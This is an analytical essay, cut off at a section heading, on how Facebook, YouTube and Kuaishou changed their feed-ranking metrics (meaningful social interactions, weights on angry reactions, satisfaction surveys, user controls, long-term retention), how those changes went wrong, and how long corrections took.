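Facebook made its best-known metric change after likes, comments and reshares declined through 2017. People had also been posting less about their own lives for years. A Facebook data scientist later admitted that the company's teams never really found out why, though they suspected that professional videos were crowding out posts from friends.

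In January 2018, Facebook made "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, the basis of its feed. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, announced that it would favour posts that start conversations, especially among friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg said research had found that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found from internal documents that Facebook also made the change because it feared users would eventually leave.

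Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how Facebook chose the weights in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also analysed experiments that had given some people's posts extra likes or comments, to predict how much more those people would post. Only the survey measured what people value. Many respondents didn't much value having their posts reshared, and they cared more about who was interacting with them than about how.

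Facebook's formula for early 2018 gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant, so an insult could score as highly as a kind message. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people only shared a group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A significant comment from a stranger therefore earned 9 points, the same as nine likes at full value.

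The change worked by the company's usual measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that comments were falling more slowly and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but time spent looking at the feed rose, according to a later internal note that Metz cites. The two documents may have used different measures.

The results for well-being, the stated purpose of MSI, were poor. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 holdout test in which MSI increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. If 40% of users gave the top answer without MSI (another invented share), 40.2% would give it with MSI. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users who had the recent MSI changes and a group it had held back for six months. If the two groups were equal in size,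 a survey that large would usually detect a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any average benefit was probably tiny.

In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. This could be consistent with the holdout test. If publishers had started writing for the new formula, both groups' feeds could have got worse while the difference between them stayed small.

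### Anger as a positive signal

After Facebook introduced the new formula, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to the company in the autumn of 2018 that BuzzFeed's most divisive content was going viral while its other work struggled. He cited a post about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, which received 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, which gave Peretti a reason to complain, but that November a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. The researcher found the same pattern after adding 13 other popular publishers and sites to the analysis.

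Political parties told Facebook much the same. Two company researchers wrote in April 2019 that one party in Poland estimated its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians have a motive to blame an algorithm for their negative campaigning. Facebook replied publicly that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, which may be true but doesn't address the change the Polish party reported in its own posts.

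Outside data is suggestive at best. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab described a report by the tracking company NewsWhip in which divisive topics were doing well and angry reactions dominated many pages. It added that this content might have become more popular even without the algorithm promoting it.

The angry reaction is the clearest case of a faulty weight, because Facebook eventually removed the weight and measured the result. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017, each of the five emoji reactions counted as much as five likes, because Facebook assumed that a reaction showed stronger feeling. A staff member soon warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to four likes. Its data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were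 much more frequent on toxic posts, misinformation and low-quality news. Employees proposed cutting the weight of anger alone, but the company rejected this more than once. One staff member later explained that Facebook was being cautious and didn't want to treat some emotions as better than others.

In 2020, Facebook lowered the weight of all reactions to 1.5 and then, in September, set the weight of anger to zero. Its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. The final choice for anger's weight was between zero and 0.5. Metz quotes a document in which employees say they consulted the communications department about which would be more "externally defendable".

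Reason (2021) objected that press coverage made too much of the angry reaction, since "love" had the same weight and users clicked it about 25 times as often. In a typical week there were 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions. At the original weights, anger made up less than 2% of the points from these three reactions. Reason is right that Facebook wasn't mainly rewarding anger, but a ranking formula compares posts with each other, and angry reactions were concentrated on particular posts. A post with 1,000 angry reactions and 100 likes would score 5,100 and beat one with 5,000 likes. Anger's small share of the points may also explain why Facebook lost so little by removing its weight.

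Some users would have thought that the angry reaction would get them less of the content they reacted to. Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged people to use it to show that they disliked something, but the algorithm responded by showing them more of it. An outer loop that learns from complaints can fail in the same way if the inner loop has already counted the complaints as reward.

A separate fault made corrections weaker than they looked. When Facebook judged a post harmful, it could halve the post's score. The average score was a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Such a post would still have been at the top of the feed after its score was halved twenty times.

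### Political posts without comments and shares

When Facebook removed the angry reaction from the score, it kept the larger weights on comments and reshares. In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who aren't friends or followers of the original poster. His colleagues later focused on "downstream MSI", a term that raised a post's score if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment or share. In tests, reducing this term for political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made the change in the spring of 2020.

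Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other topics. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing it but wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The company was therefore judging a correction to MSI by its effect on MSI. The more a metric overvalues arguments, the more it falls when they are removed, and the more likely this rule is to block the correction.

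Facebook went further after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. In *Political Content in Feeds*, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced tests that would show people less politics. That August, the company said it would put less emphasis on predictions of whether people would comment on or share political posts. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on a later internal document, that Facebook had gone beyond this and removed these predictions from political ranking entirely.

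In May 2022, the company reported that people in the tests said they saw less of the content they didn't find valuable. But the Journal, as quoted by Social Media Today, reported that views of high-quality news publishers fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. It also reported that complaints about misinformation rose, donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell, and users disliked the result. Engagement for CNN and Fox News fell by 40% to 60%, and Zuckerberg ended the program by the end of June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*.

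Yet in July 2022, Facebook announced that it had reduced the emphasis on comments and shares for political content worldwide. Both accounts can be right if Facebook dropped the harshest version of the change and kept a milder one, which is roughly how The Washington Times (2023) describes it. The harshest version seems to have removed a useful signal along with the outrage. People may also comment on and share news because it's good, so a formula that ignores comments and shares has less information for choosing between a reliable outlet and an unreliable one.

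Facebook has since partly reversed direction. In September 2024, it introduced a setting that let people opt in to seeing more politics. It adopted a new policy in January 2025, and by May people had to opt out to see less.

### Did the faults shrink, or did they move?

Several corrections reduced the problem they targeted. The best example is Facebook's decision to set the ranking weight of the angry reaction to zero, after which it measured less of the bad content and no loss of activity. If YouTube's figures are right, its demotion of borderline videos also achieved most of its aim.

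When platforms changed the metric, new problems kept appearing in whatever the new one didn't measure. YouTube's problem was first misleading titles, then videos people regretted watching, and then videos that were false but satisfied viewers. At Facebook, quarrels became a problem after the company shifted away from passive video. When it stopped rewarding quarrels about politics, trusted publishers lost more than others did. Nobody has measured these problems on a common scale, so we can't say whether each was smaller than the one before.

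Some of these problems may also have existed before the metric changed. A few weeks after the 2016 election, the former Google engineer Guillaume Chaslot published an analysis claiming that YouTube had recommended divisive and fake news (The Markup, 2022). YouTube adopted satisfaction measures that same year, so they are unlikely to have created the problem. It may have existed for years and become a priority only when the public started to care. The evidence that a new metric created a new problem is better for Facebook, where a political party said it had changed its posts because of the algorithm.

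YouTube's target changed as well. In 2012, it wanted people to watch more. By 2019, it also wanted them not to be misled about vaccines, even by videos they enjoyed. A series of metrics can't converge while the company is still deciding what to measure. In the two-loop scheme, the user's feedback sets the target, but YouTube found a class of cases in which it wasn't willing to accept that feedback.

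Other companies may not have learned from these mistakes. Facebook's trouble with heavily weighted comments became public in 2021. Two years later, the formula Twitter published gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like.

### How long the corrections took

| Platform | Fault | First dated evidence | Correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Clicks reward misleading titles | 2011 | Watch time in suggestions, March 2012 | 2–15 months |
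| YouTube | Watch time includes viewing people regret | Unknown; metric in use since March 2012 | Satisfaction measures, 2016 | At most 4–5 years |
| YouTube | Recommendations spread false stories | Late 2016 | Demotion begins, January 2019 | About 2 years |
| Facebook | MSI reduces use on Android phones in India | April 2018 | More video in 11 countries, by end of September 2018 | About 5 months |
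| Facebook | Angry reactions promote toxic posts | Staff warning, around 2017 | Weight set to zero, September 2020 | About 3 years |
| Facebook | Reshares spread harmful political posts | April 2019 | Downstream term cut for politics and health, spring 2020 | About 1 year |
| Facebook | Comments and shares reward political attacks | April 2019 | Weight cut worldwide, July 2022 | 3 years 3 months |

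The fastest correction with clear dates was a response to a loss of users. Facebook noticed in April 2018 that MSI was hurting daily use in India, and within about five months it was mixing more video into the feed in 11 countries. Fixing the problem with angry reactions took years because it didn't show up as lost activity, even though the evidence was also fairly clear and the fix only required changing a number. An outer loop seems to correct harm faster when the harm appears in a measure its operators already watch than when someone has to persuade them to care about another one.

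These delays are probably longer than typical ones. YouTube said it made hundreds of changes to its recommendations in 2018 alone, and newspapers rarely report a fault that engineers fix within a week. But the delays may also be underestimates, because each starts from the first publicly dated evidence, and the fault may be older.

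## What did satisfaction surveys and user controls add?

The corrections at YouTube and Facebook often took years because the harm didn't show up in the numbers managers watched every day. Satisfaction surveys and user controls added users' own opinions to those numbers. They are also a feed's closest equivalent to the user feedback that would guide Silver and Sutton's agents.

In published tests, satisfaction surveys and user controls both improved what users reported, mostly by 0.5% to 4%. But very few users answer a survey or change a setting, so a platform has to predict how everyone else would have responded. When the platform ranks by these predictions, they become another proxy.

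### Predicting the answers people don't give

Platforms that use item-level surveys in ranking follow roughly the same steps:

1. The platform picks a small random sample of users and asks each of them about an item they have just seen.
2. Engineers train a model on the answers, so that it can predict what any user would say about any item.
3. They add the predicted answer to the ranking score, with its own weight.
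4. They keep some answers out of the training data and check the model's predictions against them.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up already used such surveys. Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the paper, discussed them in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. He said that predicting someone's survey answer isn't really different from predicting whether they will click. Surveys help because the platform can choose what to ask, whereas a click is ambiguous.

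YouTube's version produces the "valued watchtime" described in the previous section, which counts only videos the viewer rates four or five stars. Goodrow says YouTube also asks people why they gave a very low or high rating, for example whether the video was inspirational or meaningful. In the example with three videos, the third formula (expected minutes multiplied by the share of high ratings) is roughly the valued watchtime per showing.

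Ratings can also show how much to trust other signals. If someone shares everything they watch, including videos they rate one or two stars, YouTube's system learns to give their shares little weight. In an interview reported by PPC Land, Todd Beaupré, a YouTube director, described similar adjustments for different devices. Time spent may matter more on a television, while a like may be more informative on a phone, where it is easier to press.

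Ratings contain information that viewing behaviour lacks. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than two million survey answers from a large commercial platform. People had typically finished more of the items they rated highly, but the fraction finished varied widely within each rating. Users who had finished the same fraction of an item often differed a lot in how satisfied they were, and a model given only that fraction can't tell them apart.

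### What happens when satisfaction enters the reward?

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube ranker that predicts both engagement (clicks and time spent watching) and satisfaction (likes, dismissals and ratings). The ranker multiplies the weighted predictions together, and engineers tune the weights by hand.

One network that makes all these predictions can do badly at some of them, because what helps it predict clicks may hurt its predictions of ratings. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided part of the network into "experts", smaller networks that each prediction can draw on to a different degree. They tested this live on YouTube against a ranker with one shared network:

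| Version | Computation per prediction | Time spent on recommended videos | Survey ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger shared network | 6.1 million multiplications | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million (same as baseline) | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

All the versions in the table predicted both engagement and satisfaction, so the 3.07% is what YouTube gained by predicting them better, not the benefit of ranking by satisfaction. More than half of that gain in ratings came with simply making the shared network larger.

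Christakopoulou and colleagues trained a recommender with REINFORCE, the method Chen and colleagues had used at YouTube, but with a reward that combined engagement and predicted satisfaction. In a live test, its users had more satisfying experiences and fewer unsatisfying ones than users of a version rewarded only for engagement, and both differences were statistically significant. Likes also rose, and dislikes and dismissals fell, although the researchers hadn't trained the system on any of these. These changes make it less likely that the recommender had merely found items that score well on one survey question.

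This is about as close as a deployed feed has come to Silver and Sutton's design. A neural network turns observations into a reward, and user feedback shapes part of that network. But this setup also moves user feedback from the outer loop into the inner one. The recommender searches for items with high predicted satisfaction, which will include some whose satisfaction the model overestimates.

Users' actual survey answers can still serve as a check, because the recommender optimizes only the predicted answers. If predicted satisfaction keeps rising while surveyed satisfaction stays flat, engineers know that something is wrong. They lose this check if they stop collecting answers once the prediction model seems good enough.

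### One answer in 10,000 views

The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou has one of the most recent systems of this kind, EASQ, described in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). Below some videos, the app displays the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the viewer can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain with one tap.

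Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5% of video views, since asking more often would annoy people, and fewer than 2% of those viewers respond. That gives at most one answer for every 10,000 views. Christakopoulou and colleagues had a similar response rate of around 2%, with one answer for every few thousand records of engagement.

A big platform still collects plenty of survey answers in total, but very few about any one video. At Kuaishou's rate, a video with 100,000 views gets about ten answers. If half of its viewers are satisfied, the share among ten random answers will often be off by 15 percentage points or more. So the platform needs a model that generalizes from similar videos and viewers, rather than just an average of each video's answers.

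Training such a model alongside one that predicts behaviour is awkward because survey answers are scarce. If 10,000 views supply 10,000 records of watch time and one survey answer, and each slightly adjusts the same parameters, the answer makes almost no difference. Engineers could count the answer 10,000 times, but then one careless tap would change the parameters as much as 10,000 records of watch time.

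EASQ gives the survey answers parameters of their own. Let h be the main model's internal description of a user and a video, and let a be a correction computed by a small set of extra parameters. (Li and colleagues use LoRA, a common technique for adapting a large model by training a few extra parameters.) Two parts of the system then receive slightly different inputs:

behaviour part: h + [a]

survey part: [h] + a

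The square brackets mean that this part can use the value but can't change the parameters that produced it. Training on watch time therefore can't overwrite what the extra parameters have learned from surveys, and a few odd survey answers can't destabilize the main model.

The main model alone ranks the videos when someone opens the app, so it must also use what the survey part learns. Li and colleagues adapted direct preference optimization, a method from language models that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. They paired videos that got better survey answers with videos that got worse ones, and trained the main model to rank the better video in each pair higher. In tests on recorded data, removing any of these components made the system perform worse, and removing the extra parameters hurt performance most.

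Kuaishou then tested EASQ live for seven days in two settings within its service, using a random 5.1% of its main traffic:

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Videos forwarded to others | +2.18% | +2.05% |

These changes are small for any one viewer. For example, if 60% of answers had been "satisfied" before (a hypothetical figure), a 0.93% relative increase would raise that to about 60.6%.

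### When satisfaction and watch time conflict

Li and colleagues interpret the longer viewing as a sign of lasting value to users. The survey answers improved too, so this is better evidence than watch time alone. But the most important question about satisfaction surveys is what a company does when they favour a ranking that people watch less. This test can't answer it, because Kuaishou didn't have to give up watch time to get better survey answers.

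Satisfaction and watch time can both rise if the old ranking was making mistakes that hurt both, such as showing people videos that they neither liked nor watched. Once those mistakes are fixed, the company faces choices like the one between videos A and C in the earlier example, where showing the better-rated video cuts expected viewing from 0.64 minutes to 0.30. One could test how a platform handles these choices by increasing the weight on survey predictions until watch time fell, then seeing which setting the company keeps. Zuckerberg's reluctance to accept a material loss of MSI suggests that a setting that lowers watch time could be hard to get approved at Facebook.

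The researchers deliberately worded Kuaishou's question to capture the viewer's immediate impression of the current video, so it also misses conflicts between enjoying each clip and regretting the session. Someone might honestly tap "satisfied" on forty clips in a row and still wish they had stopped after ten and gone to bed. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a long session leaves the user worse off because of what they could have been doing instead, which people may not consider when judging a single clip.

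The app also waits to ask until someone has watched for at least seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. This excludes people who have barely seen it, but also viewers who left in disgust after two seconds. The watch-time data still records their early exit, but the survey makes the video look better than it would if everyone answered.

### How good are the predictions?

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual survey answers, although it could do better in some cases. A correlation that weak means that if half of all answers are favourable and the model predicts a favourable answer half the time, it will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

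A weak prediction of survey answers can still be useful when a platform makes billions of choices. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the item with the highest prediction out of a thousand will on average get an answer about 0.65 standard deviations better than a typical item's. A perfect model would find an item 3.2 standard deviations better, so ranking by the weak prediction gets about a fifth of the possible improvement.

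The figure may also understate the models' accuracy, because people's answers are noisy. The same person might rate the same video four stars after dinner and three when tired. If two answers from one person about one video correlated at 0.5, a model whose predictions correlated at 0.2 with single answers would correlate at about 0.28 with the person's average opinion.

Small prediction errors matter most when two videos have similar scores. In the three-video example, A scored 0.24 and C scored 0.192, because 80% of A's viewers rated it highly and only 30% of C's did. Suppose the model predicts 40% for C instead of 30%. C's score becomes 0.64 × 0.40 = 0.256, and C ranks first again. Any prediction above 37.5% has this effect. The company could give ratings more weight, for instance by squaring the predicted share. That would put A back in first place (0.192 against about 0.102), but it would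 also roughly double the effect of each small percentage error in the predictions, including errors for other videos.

Several platforms also reported that the same model's accuracy varied between subjects, such as cats and politics, or between groups of users. An average correlation may therefore be a poor measure of how well the model works on the posts that worry people most.

### The people who answer

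A platform chooses at random whom to ask, but the people who respond are not a random sample. Suppose that viewers who liked a video are twice as likely to answer as those who didn't. The share of favourable answers would rise from 30% to 46% for C and from 80% to 89% for A. C would score 0.295 and A 0.267, so C would win even if the model predicted the answers perfectly.

Checking predictions against withheld answers can't reveal this bias, because the withheld answers come from the same unusual 2% of people. To find it, a company would have to get answers from people who normally ignore the question, perhaps by paying a small random group to answer every time, and compare those answers with the usual ones.

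Random sampling makes survey results harder to manipulate, because users can't choose when they receive a survey, whereas they can press "dislike" at any time. Even so, Fortune (2019) reported that groups of YouTube viewers had coordinated campaigns of negative survey responses.

Low response rates make such campaigns more effective. If 1,000 protesters and 100,000 ordinary viewers watched a video on a platform with Kuaishou's rates, about five protesters would get the survey, and all of them would answer. About 500 ordinary viewers would get it, and at most ten or so would answer. The protesters would make up 1% of the audience but give at least about a third of the answers. Training a model on many videos would dilute their effect, but the model would still have to learn to discount the protest answers instead of treating them as honest opinions.

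### Who chooses the question?

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the results. Cunningham and colleagues report that asking users whether a post makes them angry often gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger people in general. Workshop participants also found it hard to get people to use the lower part of a five-point scale. Most posts count as "worth your time", so that question does little to separate decent posts from excellent ones.

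YouTube has tried to address this problem with a five-option scale, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", on which four options were positive. The same problem could affect valued watchtime. If most viewers give four stars to anything they don't mind, the metric counts videos they merely tolerated as fully as videos they loved.

A company can also choose survey questions that produce the answers it wants. Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world", and former employees have claimed that it chose this question because the answers agreed with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can experiment with wording until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Facebook could then justify demoting a post by citing users' opinions of such posts, instead of defending its own judgement that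 the post is false.

More charitably, a question about the world asks people about something other than their own enjoyment, and YouTube needed that when viewers were happy with flat-earth videos. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation by 12%. If a question helps identify false posts, using it may be sensible whatever the company's motives. But the answers are then no longer independent evidence that users agree with the company, because it would have discarded the question if they hadn't agreed.

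To show that their survey was valid, Kuaishou's researchers checked that people who answered "satisfied" engaged more with the video and people who answered "dissatisfied" engaged less. That agreement suggests that people weren't tapping at random. But a survey that agreed perfectly with engagement would add no information. Only the answers that disagree with engagement could correct it, and the check doesn't show whether those answers are accurate or noise.

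### Asking about the whole experience

Platforms also survey users about their experience as a whole. This is closer to what Silver and Sutton describe, where a user tells an agent how satisfied they are with its overall behaviour. The workshop found that these surveys detect specific problems well but are poor at showing whether a ranking change has made people happier.

YouTube has asked people whether their home page contained too many spoilers or clickbait videos, or too few new topics. The company also learned from surveys that people see the same recommendation too often, and Beaupré said in the interview reported by PPC Land that his team had tested hard limits on repeats. Meta has asked users of Facebook and Instagram whether they encountered bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. These surveys can uncover harassment that a classifier misses because whether a message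 is harassment depends on who sent it.

General satisfaction hardly changes when platforms adjust their ranking or design. Two platforms said they had used satisfaction with the product to evaluate changes, and the participants agreed that most ranking changes affected it too little to detect reliably. An internal Facebook document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but didn't affect general well-being. Effects on broad outcomes like well-being and polarization are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months.

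Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations with the usual 80% reliability takes about 6,300 people in each group. Facebook can easily run such a test, but an agent with one user can't. If the user rates it once a week and the ratings are independent, comparing two settings of its reward function takes about 16 weeks each, even if one is better by a full standard deviation. The fitness agent at the beginning corrected itself after a couple of low ratings, but that example assumed that nothing else affects the user's satisfaction. A bad week at work could also produce two low ratings in a row.

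An agent may have larger effects to detect than a feed does, since it can change a person's whole exercise plan and a feed can only reorder posts. The agent could also ask about specific problems, such as tiredness or a sore knee. One platform said at the workshop that "a narrow scope works," and the platforms' experience suggests that specific questions would be more useful than an overall score.

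### Controls that few people use

Controls let people correct the feed without waiting for a survey. However, most platforms reported that only a few percent of users use controls other than the follow button. Stray puts the share at 1% or 2%. Twitter let users switch off the algorithmic feed, and researchers estimated in 2022 that between 1% and 10% had done so.

Low use of a control doesn't show that people are content with the default. According to a 2021 Meta document quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they were visible by default, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

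The second number also means that 65% of people changed the setting to make like counts visible again. If the two groups were similar, about two-thirds of users want to see the counts enough to change a setting, fewer than 1% want to hide them that much, and around 34% accept whatever the company chooses. We can learn almost nothing about that last group's preferences from the setting. Because this control changes how posts look rather than which posts appear, the numbers may differ for ranking controls, but an unchanged default would still be weak evidence of what users prefer.

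Companies can raise these numbers by making controls easier to find. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold through steps such as introducing the controls to new users, prompting people during a session and putting a control on every item. According to other Meta documents from 2022, quoted in the same lawsuit, young users rarely change their settings, and some found it "overwhelming" to try to change their notifications.

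A control can also help people who never use it. Facebook put a small X in the corner of each post, which removes the post from the user's feed. It then used this kind of feedback to train a model that predicts whether someone will dislike a post, and added that prediction to the ranking. Negative reactions were only about 0.5% as common as positive ones, yet a 2022 analysis found the following changes compared with a control group:

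| What Facebook measured | Change |
|---|---|
| Posts are "worth your time" | +3.3% |
| Posts help people understand political issues | +3.9% |
| Posts lead to useful political discussions | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of viral inflammatory content | −8% to −10% |

These are some of the largest published gains from any change based on user feedback. The X is probably such a useful signal because nobody presses it to get more of the same post. The angry emoji was less clear, and Facebook had counted it as a positive sign even when people used it to complain. The gains also appear in surveys separate from the button, so they can't simply reflect people pressing it less.

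But the people who use negative controls are a self-selected minority, and they may be trying to influence what others see. A 2019 study found Twitter users reporting and dismissing posts to promote a cause or their own account. When a platform trains a ranking model on this behaviour, a small organized group can push posts it opposes down in everyone's feed. Some companies limit how much one user's reports count, or give each user a trust score. Facebook also looked for accounts that drew negative reactions from many kinds of people. This method identified low-quality content and is harder for a single faction to fake.

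### Does pressing the button change anything?

Users can't easily tell when a platform's button does very little, because their recommendations also change for other reasons. Suppose someone sees ten videos about a celebrity trial in one week, presses "Not interested", and sees four the next week. That is a 60% drop, but part of it may have happened because the trial ended. If people who pressed a fake button went from ten videos to five, the real button removed only 20% of the videos that would otherwise have appeared.

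In 2022, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's user controls with volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to the site. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each participant who opted in to one of five groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube a message that differed by group: a dislike, a request to remove the video from the watch history, "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel". In the fifth, the button did nothing. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, compares the fifth group to patients given a placebo in a medical trial.

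On the normal site, someone who bans a whole channel is probably more annoyed than someone who presses "dislike", so a simple comparison of their later recommendations would mix up the button's effect with the person's taste. Using a shared button with random assignment removes that difference. The volunteers still aren't typical users, since most people never install an extension to fix their recommendations.

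*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) studies the question with simulated users. A simulated user can press the same button repeatedly while the rest of its behaviour stays the same, which makes the software's response easier to isolate. Simulated users can't show whether people know about the button, so the researchers also asked 300 American adults who used YouTube about past unwanted recommendations and whether they had known about each of four options for removing such recommendations.

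A control's overall effect depends on both how well it works and how many people use it. In a hypothetical case where a button removes 80% of unwanted videos for those who use it, but only 5% of affected users do, it would remove 4% of unwanted videos overall, assuming each affected user gets the same number of them. The company could truthfully say that the button works, even though it hardly helps affected users as a whole.

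### Telling the feed in words

With buttons, people can express a complaint in only a few fixed ways. Some participants at the workshop expected language models to help by letting users describe what they want. Stray's examples were asking TikTok for fewer videos about trains, or telling it that its current videos are depressing and asking for something happier. Platforms began launching such controls in 2025.

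A sentence can contain information that a rating lacks. If the fitness agent's user writes "my knee hurts when I walk this far", the agent doesn't have to guess why the score was low. Language could therefore make the outer loop much faster, if the system understands the request and can act on it.

The workshop participants saw two obstacles. People who rarely press a button may be even less willing to type a sentence, and the assistant needs enough information about each post to apply the request. A label such as "trains" is fairly easy to check, but "depressing" is harder because a viewer who wants less bad news may still want to know about a flood in their own town.

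People may also ask for things they later regret, or ask only about what they notice. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A written request such as "stop showing me people who hate Democrats" could do the same more efficiently.

Mozilla's method would work well for evaluating these controls. The platform could apply some requests immediately and delay others by a few weeks for a random group of users who had agreed to the delay. It could then compare how often the unwanted posts appeared and how people rated their feeds, with separate questions about posts they hadn't mentioned. If a control replaced the train posts with equally tiresome ones, the unwanted posts would appear less often, but people's ratings wouldn't improve.

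## Does optimizing for long-term retention solve the problem?

Few people answer surveys or use controls, but a platform can see whether every user comes back. A simpler remedy would be to keep optimizing behaviour, but over a much longer period. On this view, engagement optimization went wrong mainly because companies measured engagement over minutes. People tend to drop products that waste their time, so clickbait gets clicks today but reduces visits next month. A platform that maximizes use over several years should therefore have to serve its users well, even if its managers care only about revenue.

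Tom Cunningham, the lead author of the workshop paper, writes in a separate essay that platform managers would already give up a lot of engagement for more daily users, and a lot of daily users now for more later, if someone could convince them that the trade would work. He thinks teams get targets for short-term engagement mainly because it is easier to measure.

### Where patience paid

YouTube began ranking tabloid-style and "trashy" videos lower. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months viewing had recovered and exceeded that of a holdout group, according to an account by Goodrow cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Both groups had the same creators to choose from, so the recovery probably came from viewers noticing over time that their recommendations were better.

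The earlier Facebook experiment with fewer quality terms showed the reverse pattern, with activity higher after one month but lower after two years. In both cases, a company that decided after a few weeks would have made the wrong choice, even by its own standards.

The best-documented example comes from advertising. Adding an ad to a search page brings more clicks at first, but people who keep seeing bad ads learn to ignore ads, which Google researchers call "ads blindness". This learning is hard to measure because it is slow and small compared with the immediate effect of showing more ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to isolate it.

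One way to test whether users learn to click less when they see more ads is to show a group extra ads for several months, then give them the same ads as everyone else. If they still click less often than a control group, they must have learned to. Google also uses a method that gives results during the experiment. It compares users who have had the extra ads for months with randomly chosen users who get them for a single day. Because both groups see the same kind of page that day, a difference in how often they click reflects how the first group has adapted.

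The researchers tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Each time, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a page has four ads, each with a 2% chance of a click, so that 100 searches produce 8 clicks. The company adds a fifth ad, and users' willingness to click gradually falls towards 1.5%. After t days,

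clicks per 100 searches = 5 × (1.5 + 0.5e^(−t/40))

The page gets 10 clicks on the first day. After two weeks it gets about 9.3, so a launch test would still show a gain of 16%. The gain disappears after 64 days, and in the long run the page gets 7.5 clicks, fewer than it got with four ads.

Google's long studies usually took about three months each, so the company also built a model to predict the long-run effect from quick measurements. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that users' willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked, including the pages those ads led to. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to satisfaction after a click. It also halved the ad load on its mobile search pages over two years, and says this was good for both users and the business.

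Companies have a reason to publicize cases where treating users well was profitable, and the YouTube and Google results are both such cases. The Facebook result is harder to dismiss because it comes from internal documents and a journalist's book.

### What users can find out for themselves

These cases all involve faults that users can detect. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline is disappointed within seconds. Cunningham compares ranking by engagement to choosing which apples to stock by how they look, which would fill the shops with pretty apples that have no taste. A shop that cares about repeat customers would stock better apples, because people remember the taste. But they can't taste pesticide, so repeat business gives the shop much less reason to limit it.

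Cunningham similarly distinguishes low-quality content from what he calls sensitive content. Low-quality posts, such as spam, scams and clickbait, get engagement but usually drive people away over time, so platforms that demote them tend to gain users. Sensitive content, such as abuse, nudity, hate speech and extremely partisan politics, often gets engagement and also brings people back, so reducing it often hurts retention.

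His evidence for the second claim is weaker and seems to come largely from his own knowledge of the industry. The one academic study he cites found that filtering out the most toxic 7% of content reduced how much people consumed on Facebook by 20%, a result he finds odd. He also thinks the effects on retention are usually small, around 0.1% or less.

False stories don't fit neatly into either group. They should put readers off eventually, but many support the reader's political prejudices, and a reader who never learns that a story was false has no reason to leave.

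### People also come back out of habit

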